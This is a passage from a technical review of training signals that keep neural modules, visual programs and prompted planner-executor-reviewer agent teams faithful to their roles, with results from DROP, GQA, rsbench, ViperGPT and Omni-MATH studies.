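The team obtained pairs from the DROP questions in three ways. They searched the 18,299 training questions for pairs that were about the same passage and had a matching `find` step, and found 7,018. They used templates to write partners for 10,882 questions, such as "What were the touchdowns?" for "Who scored the longest touchdown?" Some of these are ungrammatical ("When did the Battle of Rullion Green?"), but that matters little because nobody has to answer them. Finally, they had a language model write 2,632 more. The method needs gold programs for the training questions to identify the shared steps.

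With all three kinds of pairs, answer $F_1$ rose from 70.3 to 73.5. Templates alone gave 72.3, and a network not divided into modules scored 72.8. The faithfulness score, where lower is better, improved much more with all three kinds of pairs, from 46.3 to 13.0. For `find` alone it improved from 14.3 to 4.4. On a question with three marked stretches of text, that drop in the `find` score is equivalent to raising the probability given to each stretch from about 1 percent to about 23 percent.

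These scores are not comparable with those of the 2020 study, in which the networks scored between 6.5 and 11.2. Here all the training questions had gold programs, and the overall score seems to be calculated differently, since at 46.3 it is higher than the score listed for any kind of module.

The team also held out two types of program from training. One type adds or subtracts numbers in an unfamiliar setting, such as finding the difference between the highest and lowest values. The other finds the longest or shortest event after a `filter` step, as in "Who scored the shortest touchdown in the first half?"

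| Held-out programs | Without pairs | With pairs | Undivided network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 29.5 | 47.2 | 44.1 |
| Arithmetic, gold programs in testing | 42.1 | 54.7 | – |
| Longest or shortest after `filter` | 55.6 | 62.3 | 59.3 |
| The same, gold programs in testing | 59.7 | 71.5 | – |

The test sets are small, and the lead over the undivided network could be chance when the system has to write its own programs. The gain from pairs is large, though, and it remains when gold programs rule out parsing errors, so it comes at least partly from better modules.

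### When both outputs are wrong

A loss that penalises disagreement doesn't penalise two identical mistakes. The team examined this using only questions that ask for the longest, the shortest or a count, and varied which of these types were paired with a constructed question like "What were the field goals?"

| Types with partners | Longest and shortest, answer $F_1$ | Count, answer $F_1$ | Faithfulness (lower is better) |
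|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1 | 36.2 | 110.4 |
| Longest, shortest | 85.5 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Longest, count | 81.4 | 43.0 | 99.2 |
| All three | 85.4 | 58.8 | 25.9 |

Pairing only "longest" and "how many" questions hardly made the modules more faithful. The team's explanation is that `find` can make the same mistake on both questions without being penalized, because the partner question has no recorded answer. For example, if a passage reports field goals of 20, 35 and 50 yards, `find` can return only the 50-yard one for both questions, and the loss is zero. Counting questions should discourage this, since the correct count is three, but a number alone gives little information about which words `find` should select.

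Questions about the shortest field goal make this harder, because the output for the partner question can't match both the 20-yard and the 50-yard field goal. `find` could still return those two and leave out the 35-yard one, which would work for every question type except counting. That may be why pairing "longest" with "shortest" halved the faithfulness score but barely helped with counting. With all three types, the simplest output that works is every field goal.

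In the same experiment, the "longest" and "how many" pairs also added questions but had little effect on faithfulness. This rules out the possibility that the gains came just from training on more questions.

Pairing works because it makes a module behave the same way in every program, but it would not remove a fault that suits every type of question in the training data.

### Working out the correct outputs automatically

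The GQA collection of photographs comes with scene graphs, which list the objects in each picture with their properties and relations. *Detection-based Intermediate Supervision for Visual Question Answering* uses handwritten rules to run each training question's program on the scene graph and get the correct result of every step. The result is a set of boxes for `select(giraffe)` and true or false for `exist`. While the network learns to answer questions, an additional decoder learns to output these results as sequences of coordinates or words. The training loss is the answer loss plus a weighted loss on the sequences.

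An earlier method scored the network's attention by how much each box overlapped the right one. When the right object was a napkin on a table, this also rewarded attention to the table, a laptop and a cup. The new method raised accuracy on GQA's test questions only from 60.83 to 61.31 percent. It had a larger effect on consistency between a question and the simpler questions it contains, raising scores on three measures from 58.8 to 65.0, from 44.0 to 53.6 and from 34.0 to 48.9.

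One would expect more faithful steps to improve consistency, but the study didn't score the steps. It only shows the boxes for a few example pictures. Even a good score would leave some doubt. The decoder takes each step's internal state and the image as input, but later steps don't use the boxes it produces, so removing it after training doesn't change the answers. Correct boxes would therefore show that the decoder can recover the right objects, but not that the network used them to reach its answer.

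*Multimodal Representations for Teacher-Guided Compositional Visual Reasoning* also starts from correct outputs on GQA, but gives them to the modules as inputs. Early in training, a module usually receives the correct result of the previous step. As training goes on, it more often receives what the previous module actually produced. `filter` can therefore learn its role before `find` works reliably. The paper combines this with a loss on the modules' own outputs, testing two versions of the target: the single box that best matched the correct object, or all boxes that overlapped it enough.

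| Training signal | Accuracy, single target box | Accuracy, all overlapping boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct inputs, gradually withdrawn | 54.8% | 53.6% |
| Loss on module outputs | 59.8% | 56.3% |
| Both | 63.0% | 63.2% |

Correct inputs do little by themselves because they prevent errors in the final answer from correcting earlier modules. When a later module receives the right boxes in place of `find`'s output, a wrong answer can't lead to any change in `find`. The losses on module outputs provide the missing correction. The study doesn't include a network trained with neither signal, so it is unclear whether correct inputs alone help at all.

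The team had correct outputs for many of the modules but reported only answer accuracy and some example pictures. In one example, the first step correctly selects a skateboard. The next step, `filter`, should keep the skateboard only if it is white. The skateboard isn't white, so a faithful `filter` would return nothing, but the attention moves to a white building. The paper presents this as an example of explainable reasoning. The module may have been unable to return nothing, because the attention modules whose formulas the paper gives produce values that always add up to 1.

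Performance on the training questions also dipped slightly late in training. The team attributes this partly to the modules adjusting to each other once correct inputs became rare. Scoring the modules' outputs before and after this adjustment would have shown whether it moved the modules away from their roles.

### What each signal rules out

For neuro-symbolic predictors, the theory shows which wrong solutions a training signal removes. Marconato and colleagues group the signals by the cause of shortcuts they address. The digit reader trained on the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2), both labelled 3, shows how the signals differ. Sixteen digit readers fit that training data, but only one reads every digit correctly.

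| Added signal | Cause it addresses | Digit readers that still fit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels for the 0s | The loss | 4 | Labelling every 0 |
| A second task: the product | The rules | 4 | A second answer for each pair |
| Two more tasks: the product and which digit is larger | The rules | 1 | Two more answers for each pair |
| Redrawing each picture from its digit | The loss | 8 | A second network that draws |
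| An entropy term | The loss | 8 | Almost none |
| Prototypes for 0 and 1 | The loss | 1 | Two labelled pictures |

Concept labels are the most direct training signal. An extractor that looks at the whole scene can still learn the labelled combinations of concepts and get unlabelled ones wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and each additional yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations. Vision-language models could supply labels with less human effort, but they sometimes misidentify even basic concepts.

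Multi-task training, in which the same concepts serve several sets of rules, depends on choosing the right second task. Marconato and colleagues write that requiring both the sum and the product leaves only the correct reading in their two-pair example, but a reader that swaps the two digits of a pair also fits, because neither operation depends on order. Two of the four readers in the table's second row make this swap for the pair (1, 2).

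In the driving example, the ambulance's rule for emergencies would be a well-chosen second task. If the training data covers both rules, the number of optimal maps falls from 27 to 4. All four get "pedestrian" right, and they can be wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is present.

Reconstruction, in which a second network redraws the picture, leaves only the eight one-to-one digit readers. It suits handwritten digits better than street scenes, where the second network would have to draw a pedestrian against a busy background.

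An entropy term rewards the network for using all the concept values about equally often over a batch of pictures. In the digit example, this favours the same eight one-to-one readers. The term is easy to add, but nobody has proved that it reduces the number of shortcuts in general, and it could cause errors if some concepts are rare. After training, a developer can use a few labelled pictures to correct a one-to-one reader by renaming its outputs, but renaming can't fix a reader that has merged two digits.

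These counts all assume fixed rules. If the rules are learned too, many of the benefits are lost. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels can then produce accurate concepts but leave the learned rules wrong.

### One labelled picture per concept

Prototypes need the fewest labels of the supervised methods. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have the network turn each picture $x$ into a vector $f(x)$. The prototype $m_c$ of a concept $c$ is the average vector of its labelled examples, and the probability of a concept depends on how close its prototype is:

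$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert f(x) - m_c \rVert^2\right)}{\sum_{c'} \exp\left(-\lVert f(x) - m_{c'} \rVert^2\right)}$$

With two candidates, if the squared distance is 1 to the prototype of "3" and 3 to the prototype of "8", the probability of "3" is 0.88.

The distances also affect what the network learns from the rules. In one example, a picture of a dog lies close to the prototype for "dog" and far from the one for "shark". The rules then push the "dog" output with a strength of about 2.0 and the "shark" output with a strength of 0.0005. In an ordinary network, they would push both with a strength of about 1.

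Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that one labelled picture per concept can rule out as many shortcuts as labelling every picture, provided that all pictures of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. That condition is plausible for digits, since pictures of the same digit look alike, but less so for "obstacle on the road".

They tested the method on rsbench, a collection of tasks designed to reveal reasoning shortcuts. In one of them, MNIST-EvenOdd, the network must add two handwritten digits, and in training the digits in each pair are both even or both odd. The even pairs are 0 and 6, 2 and 8, 4 and 6, and 4 and 8. A network that reads 0, 2 and 4 as 1, 3 and 5, and reads 6 and 8 as 5 and 7, still gets all these sums right.

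The study compares three kinds of predictor. DeepProbLog calculates the probability of an answer from the probabilities of the concepts, Semantic Loss penalises outputs that break the rules, and Logic Tensor Networks use a logic with degrees of truth. Each cell below gives the accuracy on the digits, then on the sums.

| Signal | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
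| Answers only | 8% / 87% | 8% / 99% | 13% / 61% |
| Reconstruction | 17% / 75% | 1% / 99% | 14% / 72% |
| Entropy term | 1% / 99% | 1% / 99% | 55% / 77% |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 1% / 75% | 30% / 99% | 26% / 77% |
| Entropy term and those labels | 97% / 96% | 38% / 99% | 98% / 97% |
| Pretraining on one picture per digit | 64% / 95% | 52% / 98% | 51% / 89% |
| Prototypes, one picture per digit | 97% / 98% | 98% / 97% | 95% / 91% |

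In the Semantic Loss column, accuracy on sums stays between 97 and 99 percent while accuracy on digits ranges from 1 to 98 percent. Where digit accuracy is low, the high sum scores probably come from familiar pairs of digits, since such poor digit readers should fail on new pairs.

Pretraining used the same labelled pictures as the prototypes and many altered copies, so the additional labels don't explain the prototypes' advantage. Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that, for two of the predictors, only the combination of reconstruction, entropy and labels matches prototypes, but in their figures an entropy term plus labels is enough.

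In the row for labels alone, the networks misread most digits. This is surprising because a network that reads each digit separately and gets 4 right should get all the even digits right, since 4 determines 6 and 8, which determine 0 and 2. Two of the predictors also got about a quarter of the sums wrong, so training had not found a full solution. With Semantic Loss, nearly all the sums were right, so either the network looked at both digits together or its sums did not come from its digit readings alone. As in Xu's experiments, the number of shortcuts possible in theory is a poor predictor of what happens in training.

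### How well do prototypes hold up?

In 2026, Galván-López and colleagues reran the prototype method with Semantic Loss as a baseline for their own method. It classified 85.4 percent of the digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 98 percent in the original study. The results varied widely over ten runs (a standard deviation of 17 points) because some runs still ended in shortcuts. The method got 73.8 percent of the sums right on pairs that mixed even and odd digits, a combination that was new to the network.

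Their own method, Soft-PNet, keeps the prototypes but handles the rules differently. For a pair labelled 10, it takes combinations such as (3, 7) and (8, 2) from a stored list of valid solutions, scores each by how well the pictures match the prototypes, and trains the network towards the combinations that score best. This avoids writing a new differentiable loss for each task.

| Task and method | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy |
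|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd, search without prototypes | 27.3% | 5.1% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, prototypes with Semantic Loss | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| MNIST-EvenOdd, Soft-PNet | 96.4% | 93.0% |
| Visual Sudoku, search without prototypes | 31.8% | 75.8% |
| Visual Sudoku, prototypes with Semantic Loss | 98.8% | 91.2% |
| Visual Sudoku, Soft-PNet | 98.6% | 89.8% |
| Kand-Logic, prototypes with Semantic Loss | 91.5% | 83.8% |
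| Kand-Logic, Soft-PNet | 90.3% | 81.6% |

In the Sudoku task, the system must decide whether a 4 × 4 board of handwritten digits is valid. A valid board stays valid if all its 1s and 2s swap places, so a system can judge boards fairly well while misreading most of the digits. Prototypes remove this ambiguity. Taking them out of Soft-PNet's scoring lowered the $F_1$ score for boards from 88.5 to 32.0.

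Kand-Logic, another rsbench task, asks whether three pictures of coloured shapes follow a common pattern. Here the labels seem to matter more than the prototypes. In the original study, DeepProbLog's concept $F_1$ rose from 0.25 to 0.94 with prototypes, but ordinary pretraining on the same examples already brought it to 0.91. The score also fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled examples, and to 0.42 when two had none.

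### Street scenes

On the dashcam pictures of BDD-OIA, no method has come close to these results. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures with all 21 concepts. Prototypes raised DeepProbLog's average concept $F_1$ from 0.08 to 0.16, but the scores varied by 0.15 around that average. Concept collapse, which measures how much a network merges different concepts, fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35, although most of the distinctions the network made were still wrong.

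Without prototypes, DeepProbLog predicted the actions with 76 percent accuracy and the concepts with 64 percent. Adding direct training on the 126 labelled pictures raised concept accuracy to 83 percent, but concept $F_1$ stayed at about 0.07. $F_1$ is the better measure here because some concepts occur in fewer than 1 percent of the pictures, so a network that never predicts them is still right about them more than 99 percent of the time. These $F_1$ scores are far below the 39.4 out of 100 from the 2023 study of the same data, so the set-ups must differ, and only comparisons within a study are safe.

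When Andolfi and Giunchiglia added more pictures labelled with actions but not concepts, the ordinary network's concept scores fell sharply, even though it kept its 126 concept-labelled pictures. The prototype version was much less affected. Training on actions can evidently outweigh a small number of concept labels.

Some of the labels also don't mean what their names suggest. Annotators marked a pedestrian only if the pedestrian was the reason the car stopped. In one picture, people are crossing in front of the car, but the light is red and the "person" label is absent. A network that detects the people would lose points. Marconato and colleagues list four methods tried on BDD-OIA (concept labels, prototypes, entropy terms, and training on concept values inferred from the answers), and none prevented all the shortcuts.

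### Rules that name the digits

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tie each network output to a single logical statement, such as "the first picture is a 2 and the second is a 3". When a rule is broken, training corrects the outputs responsible. They report fewer shortcuts on several digit tasks than with methods that spread probability over many possibilities.

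In one task, the training data has no labels for the digit 6, only a rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning what a 6 looks like, by never classifying an upside-down picture as a 9.

Another task, MNIST-Half, trains on four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Three ways of reading the digits fit these sums, including one that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. But Takemura and Inoue's rule for the label 5 requires the network to read the first picture as 2 and the second as 3. Swapping 2 and 3 breaks this rule, even though the sum is still 5.

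The rules in effect supply the digit labels, much as the loss did for the original SATNet system, so the improvement on this task may come from that information rather than from how the rules connect to the network. A comparison would be fair only if the other methods had the same rules.

### Reporting ambiguity without resolving it

Some shortcuts may remain even after developers have used every training signal they can obtain. Predictors are usually very confident about the affected concepts, so users can't tell which ones to distrust. Some methods try to make the predictor uncertain about exactly the concepts that the training data doesn't determine, without correcting them.

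A method called bears trains several concept extractors and rewards them for finding different solutions. In the driving example, one extractor might predict a red light whenever there is any reason to stop, while another predicts a pedestrian. Both lead to the right action, and so does their average, but the average gives each concept a probability of about 0.5. If the extractors all recognise green lights correctly, the average remains confident about those. A single network that predicts its concepts independently can't represent this mixture.

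According to Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 extractors are enough in practice. The method can fail if all of them learn the same shortcut, because they will then agree on a wrong concept.

NeSyDM, a newer method, needs only one model. It starts with all the concepts hidden and fills them in step by step, so each prediction can depend on earlier ones. For example, once it has predicted a red light, it can lower the probability of a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on bears in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and in recognising concepts under unfamiliar conditions.

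The uncertainty also helps decide which concepts to label. In experiments with BEARS, asking people to label the most uncertain concepts removed shortcuts with fewer labels than choosing concepts by an ordinary predictor's uncertainty, which is often uninformative.

### The signals compared

The ranges in this table are for the three kinds of predictor on MNIST-EvenOdd unless it says otherwise.

| Signal | Annotation needed | Measured effect on roles |
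|---|---|---|
| Paired questions | Gold programs; no labels for the shared step | Faithfulness score on DROP improved from 46.3 to 13.0 (lower is better) |
| Results worked out from scene graphs | Scene graphs and programs | Module outputs not scored; answers more consistent |
| Correct inputs, gradually withdrawn, with a loss on outputs | Correct outputs for most steps | Module outputs not scored; answer accuracy of up to 63.2% |
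| Labels for some concepts | Every picture of two digits | 1–30% of digits correct alone, 38–98% with an entropy term |
| A second task | More answers for each example | Can remove all shortcuts in digit addition if the tasks are well chosen |
| Reconstruction | None | 1–17% of digits correct |
| Entropy term | None | 1–55% of digits correct |
| Prototypes | One picture per concept; 126 pictures for BDD-OIA | 95–98% of digits correct, 85% in a later study; concept $F_1$ of 0.16 on BDD-OIA |
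| Outputs tied to single logical statements | Rules that may name the concepts | Fewer shortcuts reported on digit tasks |
| Several extractors, or concepts filled in step by step | None | Concepts not corrected, but more uncertainty where they are ambiguous |

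## Systems assembled from fixed models: visual programs and prompted agent teams

Training on final answers puts pressure on modules to leave their roles, which paired questions, prototypes and labels all counteract. Developers can avoid that pressure by building a system from existing models without changing their weights. For example, if `find` is an object detector with fixed weights, questions about black dogs cannot train it to leave out brown ones.

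Frozen modules can still fail to do their jobs. A detector may be bad at finding dogs, or its original training may have taught it a slightly different task from the one its new name describes. The program may be wrong. A module may also be so general that it can answer the whole question, which makes the other steps unnecessary. Final-answer accuracy also still has some influence over the parts, because developers use it to choose modules, prompts and programs.

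### Programs that call ready-made models

VisProg and ViperGPT, both from 2023, use a large language model to write a program for each question. The language model works from the question and either a few example programs or a description of the available functions, and it doesn't see the picture. ViperGPT's programs are ordinary Python. A program for counting black dogs would look roughly like this:

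```
dogs = image.find('dog')
black_dogs = [d for d in dogs if d.verify_property('dog', 'black')]
return len(black_dogs)
```

Here `find` runs an object detector, `verify_property` runs a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and `len` counts the items in a list. `simple_query` passes a question to BLIP-2, a general model for answering questions about images.

*Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes five kinds of step that VisProg uses to answer questions. LOC locates an object, CROP cuts it out of the picture, VQA answers a question about the cut-out, EVAL combines the answers with logical rules, and RESULT returns the outcome. For "Is there either a laptop or a chair that is made of plastic?", the program locates and crops both objects, checks whether each is made of plastic, and returns "yes"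 if either answer is yes.

Users can check most of what these steps pass on, because it consists of boxes, numbers and short answers. The code that combines the results has no access to the picture, so unlike Layer-count in the study of NLVR2, it can't ignore what it receives.

### Right answers from wrong programs

Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Unit Tests for More Robust Visual Programming*, had people examine 100 programs that returned the right answer to questions from GQA. CodeLlama-7B, a small open model for writing code, wrote the programs. According to the paper's abstract, 33 percent of them were still incorrect. According to the introduction, only 33 percent were correct, but the breakdown there fits the lower error rate, since 23 percent of all the programs needed major rewriting and these made up 70 percent of the incorrect ones.

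These are spurious programs, like the ones that trouble semantic parsing. A program that counts all the dogs gives the right number of black dogs whenever every dog in the picture is black. A different picture would expose it, and the team's method, ViUniT, produces such pictures automatically:

1. A language model reads the question and writes descriptions of possible pictures, each with the answer it should have. For the black dogs, one might be "a black dog and a white dog on a lawn", with the answer 1.
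2. A sampler picks five of these tests. It first covers all the different answers and then adds descriptions that are far apart in meaning.
3. An image generator draws the pictures.
4. Each of five candidate programs runs on the drawn pictures. It scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −0.1 for a crash, and the program with the best average answers the real question.

When there were many tests and candidate programs, the tests worked better if the language model wrote them without seeing the program. Tests based on a faulty program probably tend to repeat its mistake.

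CodeLlama-7B's programs were right 35.1 percent of the time on average across GQA and two image-caption matching datasets. Taking the most common answer of five programs raised this to 43.3 percent, and using tests to choose among the five raised it to 48.7 percent. More than half of the gain therefore came from having several programs, without the tests.

The effect on the programs themselves is less certain. In a second evaluation, two experienced programmers graded programs that had given right answers, 100 from each set-up. They judged 77 fully correct without tests and 86 with tests. Faulty programs therefore fell from 23 to 14, which matches the 40 percent reduction that Panagopoulou and colleagues report, but with samples of this size the difference could be chance. The fall in programs graded completely incorrect or irrelevant, from 18 to 5, is more convincing. The most common fault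 was wrong logic before selection and a missing check, such as for an empty list, after it.

Annotators judged only 75 percent of the tests correct, and the errors often arose because the image generator had left out an object. A failed test doesn't show whether the program, a vision model or the generated image is at fault. These tests are still far more informative than checks on the form of an answer. *PropTest* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2024) had a language model write tests of data types, output format and simple properties of the answer, which raised ViperGPT's accuracy on GQA by 6.0 points to 46.1 percent. But a test that only requires a number would accept the program that counts all the dogs.

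The tests can also guide training of the program writer while the vision models stay fixed. Earlier researchers had rewarded the writer for every program that returned the right answer, including spurious ones. When Panagopoulou and colleagues used the test score as the reward instead, which requires no labelled answers, accuracy was 1.3 points higher on average. The crash rate was 11.8 percent instead of 14.5 for CodeLlama's programs, and 4.7 percent instead of 11.7 for CodeGemma's.

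Finally, a system can discard a program that does badly on its tests. When this happened, the team passed the question straight to BLIP-2. For CodeLlama on GQA, this gave 54.2 percent accuracy, compared with 44.9 percent when the system used BLIP-2 only after a program crashed. But BLIP-2's direct answers have no intermediate steps to inspect.

### A module that can answer the whole question

BLIP-2 is both a fallback and one of ViperGPT's modules. In *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023) set out to measure how much it contributes to ViperGPT's performance.

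ViperGPT's developers chose a different set of modules for each task. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave it the same full set for every task, its average advantage over BLIP-2 alone on GQA and OK-VQA, a benchmark that requires outside knowledge, fell from 8.7 points to −0.8. So the reported gain seems to have come largely from the developers choosing modules to suit each benchmark.

They then removed either BLIP-2 or everything else from the full set. The table gives accuracy in percent. In the first four columns, the systems write their own answers and a language model judges them. In the last two, they choose from a list. For the version with only BLIP-2, each entry is the better result from two prompts.

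| System | VQAv2 | GQA | OK-VQA | A-OKVQA | A-OKVQA, choices | ScienceQA, choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 without programs | 64.8 | 51.1 | 59.5 | 63.5 | 26.2 | 37.0 |
| ViperGPT, all modules | 63.9 | 52.6 | 57.1 | 61.7 | 52.9 | 36.0 |
| ViperGPT without BLIP-2 | 55.0 | 46.9 | 49.6 | 44.9 | 43.1 | 33.2 |
| ViperGPT with only BLIP-2 | 64.4 | 47.8 | 53.8 | 57.8 | 58.9 | 47.7 |

With only BLIP-2, ViperGPT achieved 95 percent of its full performance on written answers and 122 percent on multiple choice, where the other modules evidently lowered performance. Without BLIP-2, it still achieved 84 and 87 percent. The shares add up to far more than 100 percent because the modules can substitute for each other. The system's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which module produced a given answer.

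The figure of 84 percent also depends on using a language model as the judge. Under the benchmarks' own scoring, which compares wording, removing BLIP-2 lowered accuracy from 37.2 to 7.7 percent on OK-VQA and from 39.5 to 4.9 percent on A-OKVQA. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the system kept only about 44 percent of its performance. Khandelwal and colleagues prefer the language-model judge because it was right 93 percent of the time in a sample of cases where the two methods disagreed. But that sample didn't include answers from the version without BLIP-2, and the judge was the same model that ViperGPT uses as its language module. The judge may have marked too many plausible guesses as correct.

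With BLIP-2 as the only module, the program was often a single call that passed it the question. Such a program is correct and faithful, since BLIP-2's role is to answer the question, but that role is so broad that the trace doesn't show how it reached the answer. The answer-extracting module for DROP allowed the same bypass, but there it also made the other modules worse. ViperGPT's detector is frozen, so bypassing it doesn't degrade it.

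Wan and colleagues' results show why developers might want such a bypass. The vision-language model InternVL1.5 answered 63.2 percent of GQA questions correctly by itself, but VisProg answered only 56.3 percent correctly with InternVL1.5 as its question-answering module. Because splitting the questions into steps lowered accuracy by about 7 points, training a program writer for accuracy alone could teach it to avoid the split.

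### Program errors and vision errors

Wan and colleagues examined 100 VisProg examples from each of three datasets (GQA, NLVR2 and Open Images) to find the source of the mistakes. Most errors came from the vision models and very few from the programs. In the laptop example, the program was right, but when asked whether the laptop was plastic, the VQA step gave the wrong answer, "no", a probability of 0.69.

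This seems to conflict with the finding that a third of the programs behind right answers were wrong, but the two studies used different program writers. DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the programs for Wan and colleagues, is a far stronger model than CodeLlama-7B. The studies also examined different cases, since tracing the causes of wrong answers leaves out the wrong programs that happened to produce right answers.

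Wan and colleagues then retrained the vision models on final answers, which brings back the pressure that freezing had removed. Normally VisProg keeps only the most likely result of each step, and this prevents an error in the answer from correcting earlier steps. Their method keeps all the candidates and adds up the probabilities. If LOC proposes several boxes, the probability of answer $a$ to the question about the object is

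$$p(a) = \sum_k p(\text{box}_k)\; p(a \mid \text{box}_k).$$

Suppose LOC gives the laptop a probability of 0.6 and a plastic tray beside it 0.4, and VQA gives "plastic" a probability of 0.2 for the laptop and 0.9 for the tray. The total is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. If the right answer is "yes", training can raise the total either by improving VQA's recognition of the laptop's plastic or by making LOC give the tray a higher probability. LOC receives only the word "laptop", not the question, which limits how far it can take over VQA's job, but it could still come to favour plastic things when asked for laptops.

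With BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, as the VQA model, retraining raised accuracy from 51.0 to 54.7 percent on GQA, from 73.6 to 81.2 percent on NLVR2 and from 44.9 to 64.9 percent on Open Images. The team also corrupted some of the training programs by randomly swapping modules or their inputs. Accuracy on GQA still reached 54.6 percent with 20 percent of the programs corrupted, and 53.6 percent with half of them corrupted. The team presents this as robustness, but it is less reassuring about faithfulness, because on the corrupted examples training rewards the modules for reaching an answer that the program often wouldn't give if every step were done properly.

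Some indirect evidence suggests that the modules kept to their roles. After training on GQA, VisProg with InternVL1.5 improved by 4.1 points on Open Images, which it had not trained on, while InternVL1.5 trained without a program improved by only 1.7. Modules that had learned tricks specific to GQA would be less likely to transfer this well. However, apart from a few worked examples and the count of error causes, the study measured the programs' answers, not the outputs of LOC and VQA.

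### Using a program only where it has worked

ViperGPT and VisProg write a new program for every question. *VisualCoding* (Liu, Jin and Li, 2026) instead has a language model write one program for a whole family of questions, such as finding a path through a maze. The system runs the program on labelled training pictures, shows the language model which answers were wrong, and lets it revise the code, after which the program stays fixed.

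The system also learns when to trust the program. Along with its answer, each program reports diagnostics. For instance, a program that looks for a repeating pattern also reports how strong the repetition is. A scope rule uses these diagnostics to accept or reject the answer. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the rule accepts the answer to training question $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if that answer is right. The system looks for the rule that accepts the most answers,

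$$\max \sum_i s_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{\sum_i s_i c_i}{\sum_i s_i} \ge \tau \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i s_i \ge n_{\min},$$

where $\tau$ is the required share of right answers and $n_{\min}$ is the smallest number of accepted answers that counts as enough evidence. If a rule accepts 30 answers out of 40 and 29 of them are right, the share is 97 percent. The system also refits the rule with one question left out at a time, to see whether it depends too much on single examples, and discards programs whose rule accepts less than half of the training questions.

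On a new question, the system returns the program's answer if the rule accepts it. Otherwise, an ordinary AI agent with tools answers without seeing the program's output. Liu and colleagues tested this on 2,960 questions from 69 families. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 66.8 to 76.1 percent, while the best competing method reached 71.7 percent. With the weaker GPT-5.4-mini, which reused the finished programs and rules unchanged, accuracy rose from 34.7 to 63.7 percent.

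Having the program return the answer directly also worked better than giving it to the agent as a tool or as written advice. An agent can misapply advice. In one maze, its written instructions prohibited crossing blue wall cells, but it still described a route through them. Running the program by itself avoids this problem because the stated steps are the ones executed.

The scope rule depends only on whether answers are right, so a spurious program can pass if it happens to answer correctly on all the training pictures. That is less likely than with a program written for one question and one picture. The method also suits these benchmarks particularly well because they include many mazes, games and visual puzzles in which plain code can measure much of what matters. Counting dogs in photographs still requires a detector, and the code around the detector can't make it better at finding dogs.

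### A planner, an executor and a reviewer

An object detector can't plan or do arithmetic, which helps keep it to its role. But in a team of prompted language models, each agent could do the whole task, and often only its prompt restricts it to one part.

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, tested what such prompts achieve. In their teams, a planner breaks a problem down, an executor carries out the plan and a reviewer criticises the result. One model plays all three agents. Each agent sends one message per cycle, and a team has at most six cycles per problem. If the reviewer approves, the answer goes to an evaluator that has the correct solution. The evaluator ends the run if the answer is right, and otherwise returns a "fail" with a hint. If the reviewer doesn't approve, the team starts the next cycle without feedback from the evaluator.

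The study compared three versions of this team:

- With **prompted roles**, the instructions describe each job. They forbid the planner to calculate or to state a final answer.
- With **roles deleted**, all three agents receive the same short prompt, which tells them that they are solving the problem together and asks for their current best answer. The third agent still decides whether to submit.
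- With **enforced roles**, each agent must fill in a fixed message format. The planner's format has no field for an answer. The executor receives the problem and the plan, and the reviewer can accept or criticise the executor's answer but can't write its own.

The main measure is functional collapse, the share of problems on which all three agents state their own final answer in the first cycle. When this happens, the team is effectively three solvers working one after another. The figures are for Omni-MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The team with deleted roles never sees the evaluator's feedback, but this makes no difference in the first cycle.

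| Measure | gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-120b | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional collapse, prompted roles | 0.0% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Functional collapse, roles deleted | 97.6% | 84.6% | 87.2% |
| Planner states an answer, prompted roles | 0.0% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Planner states an answer, roles deleted | 97.9% | 89.8% | 88.9% |

Prompts can evidently make fixed models divide up the work, but nearly all of the division comes from forbidding the planner to give an answer. Even with role prompts, the reviewer stated an answer in 49 to 82 percent of first cycles. The low collapse rates also depend on what counts as stating an answer. If any "therefore" or "= number" counts, the collapse rate with role prompts ranges from 33 to 89 percent, which is still lower than with the roles deleted. Part of that difference arises because the prompt without roles asks every agent for an answer.

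Dividing the work didn't make the first submitted answer more accurate. With gemma-4 the two teams were equally accurate, with Llama-3.3 there was no clear difference, and with gpt-oss the team without roles scored 5.0 points higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that gpt-oss varies more from one attempt to the next, so three independent solutions give it more chances to be right.

### What the reviewer controls

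The teams differed much more after a wrong first answer. With gemma-4 on Omni-MATH, the team with prompted roles recovered, meaning it still ended with the right answer, in 22.2 percent of these runs. A team without roles that did see the evaluator's feedback recovered in 60.9 percent. Both teams first got 236 of the same problems wrong. Only the team without roles recovered on 89 of them, and only the team with roles recovered on 4. Final accuracy was 92.1 percent without roles and 84.6 percent with them. The team without roles also recovered more often in the other four combinations of model and benchmark.

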